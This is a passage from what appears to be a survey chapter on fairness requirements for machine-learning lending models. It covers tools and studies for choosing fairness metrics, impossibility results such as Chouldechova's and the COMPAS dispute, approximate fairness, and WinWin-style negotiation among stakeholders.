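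In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Di Nucci and Palomba (2026) take their method from safety engineering instead. In a hazard analysis, engineers look for ways a process could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it, so it suits discrimination better than a method built around attackers. They demonstrated their Fairness Hazard Analysis on a hiring process that uses AI and discussed it with two focus groups. Participants found it useful and stressed that it needs people with different kinds of expertise. This is early evidence, and it doesn't show whether the method finds problems that an ordinary interview would miss.

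### Software that suggests features and definitions

Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues (2024), in *ReFAIR*, try to draw engineers' attention to fairness as soon as they write a requirement. Their software, ReFair, reads user stories, which are one-sentence requirements of the form "As a loan officer, I want to predict repayment, so that I can decide faster." It works in four steps:

1. It converts the words of the story into numbers that represent their meaning.
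2. One classifier picks the most likely field of application from a list of 34, such as finance and marketing. Another picks the likely machine learning tasks from a list of 25.
3. The software looks up the sensitive features for that field and those tasks in a table, which draws on more than 250 datasets from fairness research.
4. It recommends the features that are relevant to both the field and the tasks.

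For a story about a marketer who wants to find customers with similar preferences, ReFair recommends considering working activity, age, gender, geography, sex and race.

Ferrara and his co-authors found no suitable collection of user stories for testing, so they had ChatGPT write one. They discarded about 3,000 poor stories and kept 12,401. ReFair identified the field correctly about 98% of the time. It scored about 90% at identifying the tasks, on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly assigned ones. Its final list of features matched the answer key exactly for 11,969 stories, or 97%.

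However, the answer key came from the same table that ReFair uses, so if ReFair identifies a story's field and tasks correctly, its features are correct by definition. The 97% shows that the software can recognise what a story is about, but not that the recommended features are the ones applicants would worry about. Ferrara and colleagues also had 20 machine learning engineers write 119 requirements by hand. They had no answer key for these, but noticed that ReFair had trouble with the vague ones written by engineers who did not know the field. An engineer could use ReFair's list as a reminder before an interview, as long as applicants can add to it.

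Once the bank has a list of features, it needs a definition of fairness. Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-based Software*, offer a decision tree for choosing one, along with a taxonomy of the definitions and a preliminary assessment in a real setting. With such a tree, an engineer answers a question, follows the matching branch to the next question, and ends at a criterion. A very small tree for lending might look like this:

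- Do the bank's records show reliably who merits a loan? If not, use demographic parity.
- If they do, which mistake matters more? If it is refusing people who would repay, use equal opportunity. If it is lending to people who would not, use predictive equality. If both matter equally, use equalized odds.

There may be no correct interpretation of a contested value like fairness, although Baresi and his co-authors intend their tree to guide engineers to "the correct interpretation" of it. Someone who thinks that past exclusion has distorted repayment records will answer no to the first question above, and the risk department will answer yes. The engineer should therefore go through the tree separately with each stakeholder. If they arrive at different criteria, the engineer can see which question they first answered differently.

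Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 29 papers and built a new tree that includes causal criteria. One criterion they describe, equality of effort, compares how much similar people in two groups would have to change to reach the same outcome. In lending, it might measure how much more an applicant in group B would have to save than a similar applicant in group A to get the loan. Applicants may find this easier to discuss than a conditional probability, but the result depends on assumptions about cause and effect, and several causal models can fit the same data equally well.

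### Inferring a metric from choices

People who can't name a metric can often say which of two results they prefer. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Gaurush Hiranandani, Harikrishna Narasimhan and Oluwasanmi Koyejo, 2020) presents a procedure that repeatedly asks someone to choose between two sets of results that a classifier could produce. From the choices, it infers how much weight the person gives to errors and how much to differences between groups.

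Here is a simplified version for lending. Assume that a stakeholder judges a model by adding its error rate to *w* times the gap between the groups' approval rates among creditworthy applicants. The lower the total, the better the model. The weight *w* is somewhere between 0 and 1, and the stakeholder couldn't state it if asked. The engineer presents this choice:

| | Errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|
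| Model P | 14% | 10 points |
| Model Q | 18% | 0 points |

Model P's total is 14 + 10*w*, and model Q's is 18. If the stakeholder prefers Q, then 14 + 10*w* is more than 18, so *w* is above 0.4. The engineer then raises Q's errors to 21%, which makes the totals equal at *w* = 0.7. If the stakeholder now prefers P, *w* is between 0.4 and 0.7. A well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so ten such questions would be enough to find *w* to within about a thousandth.

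This method makes people consider what they would give up for a smaller gap, which naming a threshold does not require. The full version handles several groups and different kinds of error, and tolerates some inconsistent answers, although Hiranandani and his co-authors tested it on simulated answers rather than on people. The main drawback for a contested value is that the engineer chooses the form of the metric in advance. A stakeholder who cares about equal approval rates for all applicants, or about getting an explanation, could still answer the questions and would end up with a value for *w* that looks precise but measures the wrong thing.

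### What lay people chose

Two recent studies from the University of Glasgow asked people without AI training to set the fairness criteria themselves. For *I think this is fair* (2026, first released in 2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues recruited 30 people, each of whom spent nearly two hours with a researcher. Participants explored a model trained on the German credit data that Verma and Rubin had also used. They chose and ranked the features on which the model should not discriminate. For each feature, they then picked a metric from a list of eight or described their own, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. They could change their ranking at the end.

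The analysis covers 26 people, who chose six features each on average. The most common choices were gender and foreign worker status, with 21 people each, and age, with 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. None of these three is on ReFair's list for its marketing example. One participant called the use of telephone data "just nonsense", and another thought the bank should not prejudge whether one purpose is better than another.

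Twenty of the 26 people used different metrics for different features. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular metric, with 31 choices, followed by self-defined metrics with 28 and equal opportunity with 20. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is among the metrics experts use most.

The participants also tolerated little deviation from fairness. For example, those who applied equalized odds to foreign workers accepted 3.2% on average, and those who applied counterfactual fairness to age accepted 6%. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the 10% or 20% that experts commonly allow. The comparison is loose, because the 20% comes from a rule about the ratio of two approval rates, while 6% on counterfactual fairness means that six decisions in a hundred may change when the applicant's age is changed. Participants also didn't have to give anything up to set a strict limit. Someone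 who asks for 3% might accept 8% after learning how many more applicants would get loans they could not repay under the stricter limit.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, the 18 participants had more freedom. They first explained fairness in their own words. They then saw the existing metrics as examples, and built criteria with a tool that let them combine metrics, write new formulas or make rules about the model's inputs. When the tool could not express an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session. Together they produced 47 criteria:

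| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender |
| A new metric for results | 6 | 5 | The share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses, regardless of group |
| A rule about inputs | 18 | 12 | The model must not use gender, foreign worker status or telephone |

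The last three rows are the self-defined criteria, which make up 32 of the 47. Thirteen of the 18 participants wanted to protect groups beyond those the law protects, such as people with more than two dependants. Luo and colleagues tested participants' understanding of the concepts afterwards, and the average score was 89 out of 100. Lay people seem able to do this work, given an hour and a half and a researcher's help.

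A bank should not copy these criteria directly into a specification. Nine people wanted to exclude certain features from the model, and one asked why a bank would collect data on gender at all. Even if the model excludes gender, other features may reveal it, and a bank that doesn't record gender can't measure the gap between men and women. The engineer should treat a rule that excludes a feature as a proposed solution and ask what it is for, as with the rationale on a Volere card. If the purpose is that women should not be disadvantaged for being women, the bank may need a different rule.

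These participants may also not represent refused applicants well. In *I think this is fair*, 29 of the 30 participants had a degree and 16 had never applied for a loan. In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, 12 of the 18 had successfully applied for a loan and 5 had no experience of loans. Thirteen deliberately imagined themselves in other people's positions to think of possible biases. Non-claimants in the welfare experiments got this kind of guess wrong. Five drew on disadvantages of their own, including an immigrant who recalled being rejected for being an immigrant.

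### Whether elicitation creates what it records

In *I think this is fair*, 10 of the 26 participants changed their priorities before the session ended, though mostly in small ways. Nine people reordered their lists, eight of them by moving a single feature, and the tenth replaced one feature with another. The changes could suggest that people had no settled view of fairness and that the researchers partly created the views they recorded, but the small size of most changes seems to make this less likely.

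Differences between the two studies are stronger evidence for the sceptic. *I think this is fair* was about the fairness of results, so the analysis left out four people who cared only about which information the model should use. The tool in *Empowering Affected Individuals* allowed rules about inputs, and two-thirds of participants wrote at least one. Demographic parity, which nobody had chosen from the first tool's list of eight metrics, appeared in three of the combined criteria. The first tool also described each metric's strengths and limitations, and a different description might have made demographic parity more popular.

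The list of features people see also affects which concerns they raise. In *Empowering Affected Individuals*, people typically formed their ideas by reading the model's features and considering which could cause bias. Someone who sees "telephone" on such a list may object to it without having thought about telephones and credit before, and is less likely to mention interest rates or rude staff, which are not on the list.

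One reply is that people develop usability needs in the same way. Few people know what they want from a loan application form until they have tried one, so engineers build prototypes to help them find out. Glinz's definition of elicitation includes creating requirements. A view formed after learning what a metric measures is also better informed than a first reaction, and may be closer to what the person would still think after years as a customer.

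The reply is right that a changed view can be a legitimate requirement, but views about fairness are harder to check than usability needs. An engineer can check usability needs against behaviour. If people ask for a shorter form and then make more mistakes with it, the engineer will see that the request was wrong. Fairness has no comparable test, because most of the evidence is what people say after reflection. The engineer therefore has to make sure that what people say doesn't depend too much on how the session was run.

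Researchers can test whether the presentation affects participants' criteria by giving half of them a different list of features, or by describing the metrics in a different order. They can also record participants' views before showing them any metrics, then ask them to explain each later change. The explanations help distinguish people who drop equalized odds because they now understand what it measures from people who drop it because the researcher seemed unimpressed. The bank could also ask the same people again some months later, when some of them will have applied for a loan and received an answer.

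## Fairness criteria that cannot be met together

A bank that asks applicants, loan officers and managers what they consider fair will probably collect several criteria. A specification that includes all of them may be impossible to satisfy, because no model can meet certain combinations.

### Why the false positive rates have to differ

The best-known proof, by Chouldechova, uses only the confusion matrix. Let *p* be a group's base rate. Let TPR (true positive rate) be the share of deserving applicants whom the bank approves, which equal opportunity compares. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approvals that are correct, which predictive parity compares. In a group of *N* applicants:

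1. *pN* people would repay, and the bank approves TPR × *pN* of them. These are the true positives.
2. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. With a PPV of 90%, that is one for every nine.
3. The group therefore has TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
4. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would not repay gives the false positive rate (FPR).

*N* cancels out, which leaves:

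FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the loan example, PPV and TPR are 90% in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 0.1. The first factor, the odds that an applicant would repay, is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in group A and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in group B. The false positive rates are therefore 40% and 15%, as in the original table.

Retraining can change PPV and TPR, but as long as each stays equal across the groups, group A's false positive rate will be about 2.7 times group B's. A better model narrows the difference between the two rates. With a PPV of 99% and a TPR of 90%, they would be 3.6% and 1.4%. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020) showed in *FACT* that all three equalities can hold only if the base rates are equal, the model has no false positives, or it has no true positives. A very cautious bank could use the second exception by approving half the creditworthy applicants in each group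 and nobody else, but it would have to pick them without error.

A bank that requires equal false positive rates must give up either equal PPVs or equal TPRs. If it keeps PPV at 90% in both groups and cuts group A's false positive rate to 15%, it can approve only 270 of the 800 creditworthy applicants in group A, down from 720. If it instead keeps TPR at 90% in both groups and lets group B's false positive rate rise to 40%, only 77% of its approvals in group B are correct, compared with 90% in group A. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal PPVs may be the best option in some cases.

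### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for models that give each person a probability. For lending, their three conditions are:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% would repay.
- Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
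- Balance for the negative class: people who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The loan figures show why. Calibrated scores average 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, matching the base rates. Let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* the average score of people who would not. Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.8 and 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means the model gives everyone who would repay a score of 1 and everyone who would not a score of 0. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgment, so replacing the model with loan officers would not remove the conflict.

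### What each side measured in the COMPAS dispute

In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica relied on error rates, Northpointe on predictive parity, and other critics of ProPublica on calibration. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending, which gives odds of 1.04 and 0.64. Even if the positive predictive value and true positive rate were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, the same as the ratio of the odds. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend, which helped raise the actual ratio of false positive rates to nearly two.

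Some critics blamed ProPublica's choice of cutoff, which counted any score above 4 out of 10 as high-risk, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at a cutoff of 7. Even after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, black defendants who did not reoffend had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk rating compared with white defendants who did not reoffend. Lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to that for white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would have required the tool to miss about 70% of the black defendants who did reoffend.

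Northpointe therefore could not have satisfied ProPublica without giving up its own criterion or much of the tool's accuracy. A court could still reasonably decide that equal false positive rates matter more than Northpointe's criterion of equal PPVs. Suppose the court gives 12 months in jail to everyone rated high-risk and none to anyone else. If the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, defendants who would not reoffend spend an average of 2.4 months longer in jail in the group with the higher rate.

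The conflict is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that people who studied school and job tests half a century ago found that their definitions of a fair test ruled each other out.

### Group fairness against individual fairness

Brun and Meliou describe a different conflict in lending, between demographic parity by race and the rule that two applicants who differ only in race must get the same decision. Suppose race is correlated with income. If a bank lends to everyone above a certain income, it follows the rule but approves a smaller share of applicants from the race with lower incomes. If it equalises the shares, it has to approve some applicants of that race who earn less than applicants it refuses from the other.

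They acknowledge that a bank could satisfy both requirements trivially, for example by lending to nobody. It could also hold a lottery, or base its decisions on something that predicts repayment and is equally common in both races, if it could find one. This conflict is therefore less strict than Chouldechova's. It arises because the bank wants to select by income, so a new source of information might ease it.

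### Comparison with other quality conflicts

Brun and Meliou compare clashes between fairness criteria to the conflict between security and usability, which a better design can often ease. For example, a bank that asks customers three security questions at every login could use a fingerprint reader instead, which is quicker for customers and harder for most thieves to get past. But no design can ease the conflict between equal PPV, TPR and FPR, because the equation linking the three rates follows from their definitions.

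Other system qualities also have mathematical limits. Engineers who keep copies of data on several computers have to deal with the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. When the connection between the computers fails, the system cannot both answer every request and guarantee that every answer uses the latest data, so engineers have to choose between them. A bank might specify that a disconnected cash machine can pay out small sums, with any overdrafts sorted out later, but must block large transfers until the connection returns.

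A bank can choose between fairness criteria and write down its choice, as it can with consistency and availability, but people are less likely to accept it. Customers who wait ten minutes for a transfer will rarely think the bank has misunderstood what "available" means, but those who wanted equal false positive rates and got predictive parity may well think it has misunderstood "fair". The CAP theorem also matters only while a connection is down, whereas unequal base rates affect every quarter's lending.

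### Meeting the criteria approximately

The impossibility results are about exact equality, and few specifications need that. Suppose the bank allows a gap of five percentage points on each criterion and raises the approval threshold for group A:

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved (TPR) | 720 of 800, 90% | 680 of 800, 85% | 540 of 600, 90% |
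| Other applicants approved (FPR) | 80 of 200, 40% | 36 of 200, 18% | 60 of 400, 15% |
| Approvals that are correct (PPV) | 90% | 95% | 90% |

All three gaps are now five points or less, although the base rates still differ by 20 points. The bank also makes slightly fewer mistakes in group A (156 rather than 160). But 40 creditworthy people in group A no longer get loans, and applicants with the same score may get different decisions. The change also works only if 44 of the 84 people whom the higher threshold excludes would not repay, which depends on the data.

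Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that such solutions are common. They counted the combinations of rates that satisfy all three criteria, in steps of one percentage point across a wide range of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

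They also looked for solutions in five real datasets. In Taiwanese loan records, where the base rates for men and women differed by about three percentage points, they could select a group of people of any size that met all three criteria. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, they found no such group. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These results suggest that many ordinary cases are close enough to those conditions for approximate fairness to be possible.

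Bell and colleagues selected these groups knowing everyone's actual outcome, however, and a bank doesn't know who will repay. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, make this objection and offer a tool that adjusts the decisions of an already trained model, partly at random. They asked it to keep the gaps on four criteria to about five points, using the COMPAS data and American census data on income:

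| | COMPAS: before, after | Income: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68%, 61% | 79%, 69% |
| Demographic parity gap | 28, 5 points | 25, 5 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 27, 3 points | 24, 5 points |
| Predictive equality gap | 19, 5 points | 9, 3 points |
| Predictive parity gap | 7, 7 points | 23, 7 points |
| False omission rate gap (not controlled) | 3, 15 points | 8, 23 points |

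The paper counts the seven-point gaps as within the limit because of statistical uncertainty. Most of the loss of accuracy is not due to the tool, since even an adjustment that used the test outcomes reached only 62% and 69%. The last row is more worrying because the groups became much less equal in false omission rate, the share of negative predictions that are wrong, while the tool was working on the other four criteria.

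Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. The violated criterion may be unimportant, because their definition includes comparisons that nobody may care about, such as the average number of telephones in each group. The result is still a good reason for a bank to test a few criteria that it didn't optimise.

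### When the base rates are wrong or can change

The equation holds for any set of records, but the records may be wrong. Chouldechova notes that COMPAS was tested against recorded reoffending, although American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the true base rates may be closer together than the recorded ones. A bank that counts late payers as defaulters could create a difference in recorded base rates in the same way. If the true base rates were equal, a model could meet all three criteria and still appear to fail on the bank's figures.

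Equalising the base rates in the training data does not solve this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which Sariola and colleagues equalised them in hiring data by changing how often each kind of record appeared. They then found parity on the usual metrics, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications.

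The decision rule can also change base rates, for example if people save more because they expect a fair chance of a loan. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that some decision rules can then satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity, even if the groups face very different costs. The proof relies on a model of behaviour, so a bank would still need evidence that its applicants behave as the model assumes.

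### Checking requirements before training a model

Kim and colleagues describe an engineer who has to build a loan model under fairness requirements from a regulator. She may try one training method after another without knowing that the requirements are impossible to meet. A consistency check, which Brun and Meliou listed as an open challenge in 2018, would let her find this out before she started.

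*FACT* treats the eight counts in the two groups' confusion matrices as unknowns and expresses each fairness criterion as an equation. The group sizes and base rates are known. If the equations have no solution, the criteria are incompatible.

Suppose a draft specification for the loan model requires demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. The last two require the TPR, *t*, and the FPR, *f*, to be the same in both groups. The model then approves 800*t* + 200*f* people in group A and 600*t* + 400*f* in group B. Demographic parity requires these totals to be equal, so *t* = *f*, and people who would repay have no better chance of a loan than people who would not. The three requirements can therefore be met together, but only by a model that is no better than a lottery. The check should also include a requirement for usefulness, for example that at least 85% of approvals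 in each group are correct. With a lottery, 80% of approvals would be correct in group A and 60% in group B, so the check would now report a conflict.

With tolerances, the equations become inequalities. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR in either group. If the bank allows five points for each gap, the total is at most ten points, so with base rates 20 points apart, TPR − FPR can be at most 50 points. A model that approves 90% of the people who would repay must then also approve at least 40% of those who would not. The risk department can reject that outcome before anyone trains a model.

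For exact criteria, an engineer could also use a catalogue of measures that can be met together. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) covers seven measures and finds twelve combinations, each of at most three measures, to which none of the others can be added.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommend that organisations compare base rates before relying on demographic parity. They note that many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it doesn't require knowing who deserved the favourable decision. But an organisation without that knowledge doesn't know its base rates either. It can at best repeat the comparison over a range of plausible base rates and report where demographic parity begins to conflict with equalized odds.

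Passing the check does not guarantee that a good enough model exists, because the data may not distinguish well between people who would and would not repay. Kim and colleagues therefore offer a second version that starts from an existing model and gives more realistic limits. Jiang and Dobriban's tool loosens the tolerances as little as possible when it can't meet them. This changes the specification, so the engineer should show stakeholders the new tolerances before accepting them.

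If the check finds a conflict, someone has to decide which criterion to drop or loosen. *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) proposes publishing the decision tree behind such a choice, with the reason for each answer. An applicant refused by a bank could then see that the bank considered requiring equal false positive rates, and why it chose not to.

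## Negotiating a criterion among stakeholders

A published decision tree explains a choice of fairness criterion that someone has already made, but stakeholders who want different criteria can also choose one together. The standard method for negotiating requirements is WinWin, which a group led by Barry Boehm at the University of Southern California proposed in 1994. *A Systematic Mapping of Software Requirements Negotiation Techniques* found that most other techniques are variations of it.

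### How WinWin works

Boehm (2000), in *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems*, recounts how he first negotiated this way by hand, on a $100 million programme for the American military research agency DARPA. Every monthly meeting ended in an agreement, but the participants then reinterpreted the agreement separately before the next meeting. They took six months to reach a shared plan, so his group built software that records what people agreed to and why.

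The method depends on what Boehm and Kitapci, in *The WinWin Approach*, call Theory W, the principle that a project succeeds if and only if all its "success-critical" stakeholders win. Deals at someone's expense tend to hurt everyone in the end. If a developer and a customer agree on a cheap and sloppy product, the users lose first, and then the customer has to pay for a better one.

A WinWin negotiation produces four kinds of record:

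- A win condition is something a stakeholder wants from the system.
- An issue is a conflict between win conditions, or a risk or doubt about one of them.
- An option is a possible way to resolve an issue.
- An agreement is a win condition that everyone accepts, or an option that they adopt.

The negotiation is finished when agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open. In the fourth version of the software, EasyWinWin, a moderator leads the stakeholders through these steps:

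1. They agree on a list of topics.
2. They write down ideas anonymously, on electronic pages that the software swaps between their screens. A session of 30 to 60 minutes typically produces 100 to 300 ideas.
3. They turn the ideas into clear win conditions, without arguing for or against any of them.
4. They define important terms in a glossary.
5. They rate the win conditions.
6. They enter issues, still without arguing.
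7. They propose options for each issue.
8. They negotiate agreements.

Win conditions that raise no issue usually become agreements automatically. The rest need persuasion, new options or what Boehm calls "horse-trading". He finds that people who already have several easy wins are more willing to trade.

The best options come from asking stakeholders why they want something. In an example from Boehm and Kitapci, one win condition is that a system runs on Windows and another is that it runs on UNIX. The developers can meet both by writing the system for the Java Virtual Machine, which runs on either.

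### A lender, a regulator and an applicants' group

Suppose a lender, a regulator and a group representing applicants from group B negotiate over the loan model. They enter these win conditions:

| Stakeholder | Win condition |
|---|---|
| Lender | At least 88% of approved applicants repay |
| Regulator | Approval rates among creditworthy applicants in groups A and B differ by at most five points |
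| Applicants' group | Overall approval rates in groups A and B differ by at most five points |
| Applicants' group | Every refused applicant gets reasons and can appeal to a person |

Nobody objects to the win condition on reasons and appeals, so it becomes an agreement. The model already satisfies the lender and the regulator, but it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The applicants' group raises this gap as an issue, and the three parties propose options.

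The bank could lower the threshold for group B until it approves 750 of that group's 1,000 applicants, or raise the threshold for group A until it approves only 650. Asked why it wants equal approval rates, the applicants' group answers that past exclusion left many people in group B with short credit records, which the model treats as a sign of risk. A third option is therefore for loan officers to review refusals that depend mainly on a short record. Suppose they reverse 40 refusals, all in group B, and 30 of those applicants would repay.

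| | Approved applicants who repay | Gap among creditworthy applicants | Gap in overall approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 90% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Lower threshold for B | 81% to 85% | 0 to 10 points | 5 points |
| Higher threshold for A | At least 89% | At least 9 points | 5 points |
| Review of short records | 90% | 5 points | 16 points |

Java reconciled the demands for two operating systems, but none of these options fully reconciles the parties here, because the groups' base rates differ. The review satisfies the lender and the regulator but gives the applicants' group only part of what it wanted. The group might still accept it if the bank also promises to publish both approval rates every year. Boehm and Kitapci would call that a success, since by "mutually satisfactory" they mean that people do not get everything they want but can count on what they were promised.

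If the applicants' group refuses, the issue stays open. Boehm and Kitapci say the stakeholders can then agree to abandon the project, preferably before building the system, or the managers can treat the open issue as a risk to the project. A bank with a profitable model is unlikely to abandon it, so its managers would probably just list the group's objection as a risk.

### What evaluations of WinWin found

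Boehm's group tested WinWin mainly on student teams at USC and Columbia University, who used it in more than 100 negotiations with real clients. Many of the clients were librarians who wanted digital collections. At USC, clients gave the teams average ratings between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5 for the planning stage. These ratings cover everything the teams did, including their prototypes, and no comparison group worked without WinWin.

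Boehm and Egyed (1998) report in *Software requirements negotiation* that the method made people more cooperative and reduced friction, and that most win conditions never became part of an issue. This is encouraging for library projects, but most of the evidence therefore comes from negotiations in which people's wishes were largely compatible.

*Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns* (Egyed and Boehm, 1999) compared 23 three-person teams working on an imaginary library system with 14 six-person teams working on real ones. The teams with real projects took longer to resolve conflicts and find options. In both sets of projects, users and customers contributed most when the teams were setting goals, while developers contributed more of the issues and options. Stakeholders took part very unevenly. If this happened at a bank, the applicants' group would say what it wanted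 and then choose from a list of options that the bank's developers had written.

Boehm acknowledges that the third version of the software enforced its rules so strictly that users had to copy all the records locked for voting into new ones just to correct a typo in one of them. Several companies and public bodies tried it but did not keep using it. A later wiki-based version needed 30 to 50 pages per team, and *Process Implications of Social Networking-Based Requirements Negotiation Tools* reports that maintaining them took more effort than it was worth.

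Two other findings matter more for fairness. In the first year of the library projects, the teams negotiated before building a prototype, and the librarians wanted to redo all the negotiations once they saw one. An applicants' group that has agreed to a criterion may react the same way when it sees whom the model refuses. Boehm and Kitapci also admit that the agreements are typically not a complete or testable specification. Enthusiastic stakeholders may approve ideals such as "anytime, anywhere" service, and they could just as easily approve a promise to be fair to every applicant, which would be equally hard to test.

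### Setting priorities

Few projects can afford every requirement, so engineers rank them, which they call prioritisation. In EasyWinWin, stakeholders rate each win condition from 1 to 10 for its importance to the business and for how easy it would be to achieve. The software then sorts the win conditions into four categories:

| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Important | "Low hanging fruits" | "Important with hurdles" |
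| Unimportant | "Maybe later" | "Forget them" |

Suppose the lender rates the importance of equal approval rates at 2, the regulator at 5 and the applicants' group at 10. The average of 5.7 looks like mild interest from everyone. To prevent this mistake, EasyWinWin shows items with little consensus in red. The moderator then asks why someone might rate the item high or low, without asking people to reveal their own votes. However, stakeholders may agree that a requirement protecting refused applicants has little importance for the business, and if it is also difficult to achieve, it goes into the category "forget them".

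The results may also depend on who sets the priorities. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* reports an experiment in which 27 pairs of software engineering students rated 24 user stories for an AI system that assesses loan applications. A rating of 4 meant high priority, and 1 meant the pair would not build the feature. Three reviewers had agreed beforehand that eight stories promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. In one story, a loan officer wants to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The researchers formed the pairs at random and asked about sexual orientation afterwards. In 13 pairs, at least one person identified as LGBTQIA+.

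| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stories promoting fairness, rated 4 | 1.69 of 8 | 2.21 of 8 |
| Stories threatening fairness, rated 1 | 5.23 of 8 | 4.29 of 8 |
| Sum of these two | 6.92 of 16 | 6.50 of 16 |
| Clear mistakes (the opposite ratings) | 2.15 of 16 | 2.29 of 16 |

The diverse pairs each rejected about one more harmful story than the other pairs, but gave top priority to fewer helpful ones. The overall difference was less than half a story out of 16. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was too small, and other differences between the pairs could explain the result. The title therefore overstates the result. More plausibly, diverse pairs may be better at noticing harm, which a larger study could test.

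The scoring also assumes that the reviewers' labels are correct. In another story, a customer with a short credit history wants the software to consider "alternative data points". Whether that is fair depends on the data. In an earlier study, for example, many of the lay people who examined the German credit model objected to its use of telephone registration.

Online surveys can collect priorities more cheaply than meetings. In 2022, researchers randomly assigned 739 crowdworkers to four stakeholder roles and had them rank five machine learning models with different balances of accuracy and fairness. Each group's priorities fitted its role. Telling participants about the other three stakeholders did not change their priorities, which suggests that this information alone is not enough to make people compromise. However, the participants only imagined their roles, and the welfare experiments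 described earlier show that people can misjudge what others want.

### Three teams choose a fairness metric

Luo and colleagues tested whether lay people can agree on a fairness metric face to face. They call their procedure EARN Fairness, for "explain, ask, review, negotiate". They recruited 18 people with no background in AI to represent people subject to a credit model's decisions. The model, a logistic regression trained on the German credit data, classified 76% of the test cases correctly.

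Each person first spent an hour with a researcher and a program that explained eight metrics. Six were group metrics: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds, predictive parity and conditional statistical parity. The other two, counterfactual fairness and consistency, concern individuals. Participants could apply the metrics to age, gender and foreign worker status, and look up the individual cases behind each number. They then ranked their top three metrics and set limits on how much unfairness they would accept.

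Seven people put conditional statistical parity first. The program offered job, savings, employment and credit history as legitimate factors for that metric. Six people put counterfactual fairness first and five put consistency first, and both counts include two people who ranked these metrics joint first. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first place each. Nobody put demographic parity first, and only two people had it in their top three.

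Supporters of conditional statistical parity liked that it compared people with similar qualifications. One participant objected that credit history and employment can depend on age, so a comparison within those categories could hide unfairness to younger people. Thirteen participants wanted to apply their group metrics to groups defined by combinations of features, such as young women.

On average, participants accepted a gap of 9.28 percentage points between groups, but their individual limits ranged from 0 to 30. For combinations of features, the average was 13 points.

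The researchers then formed three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences in different teams. One person did not attend. The teams had an hour to find a solution that every member approved, and the researchers did not intervene.

| Team | How it negotiated | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voted by majority until it was split three against three, then discussed the reasons | Conditional statistical parity first, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
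| 2 | Everyone argued for their own ranking and nobody moved, then a vote failed because the team required unanimity | Conditional statistical parity first, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | Held a debate, led by one person on each side | Counterfactual fairness first, then conditional statistical parity |

All three teams agreed, without help, to apply conditional statistical parity to combinations of features. Lay people who disagree about fairness can therefore negotiate a result within an hour, but every team did so by combining the competing metrics rather than choosing between them.

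### Whether combining metrics settles the dispute

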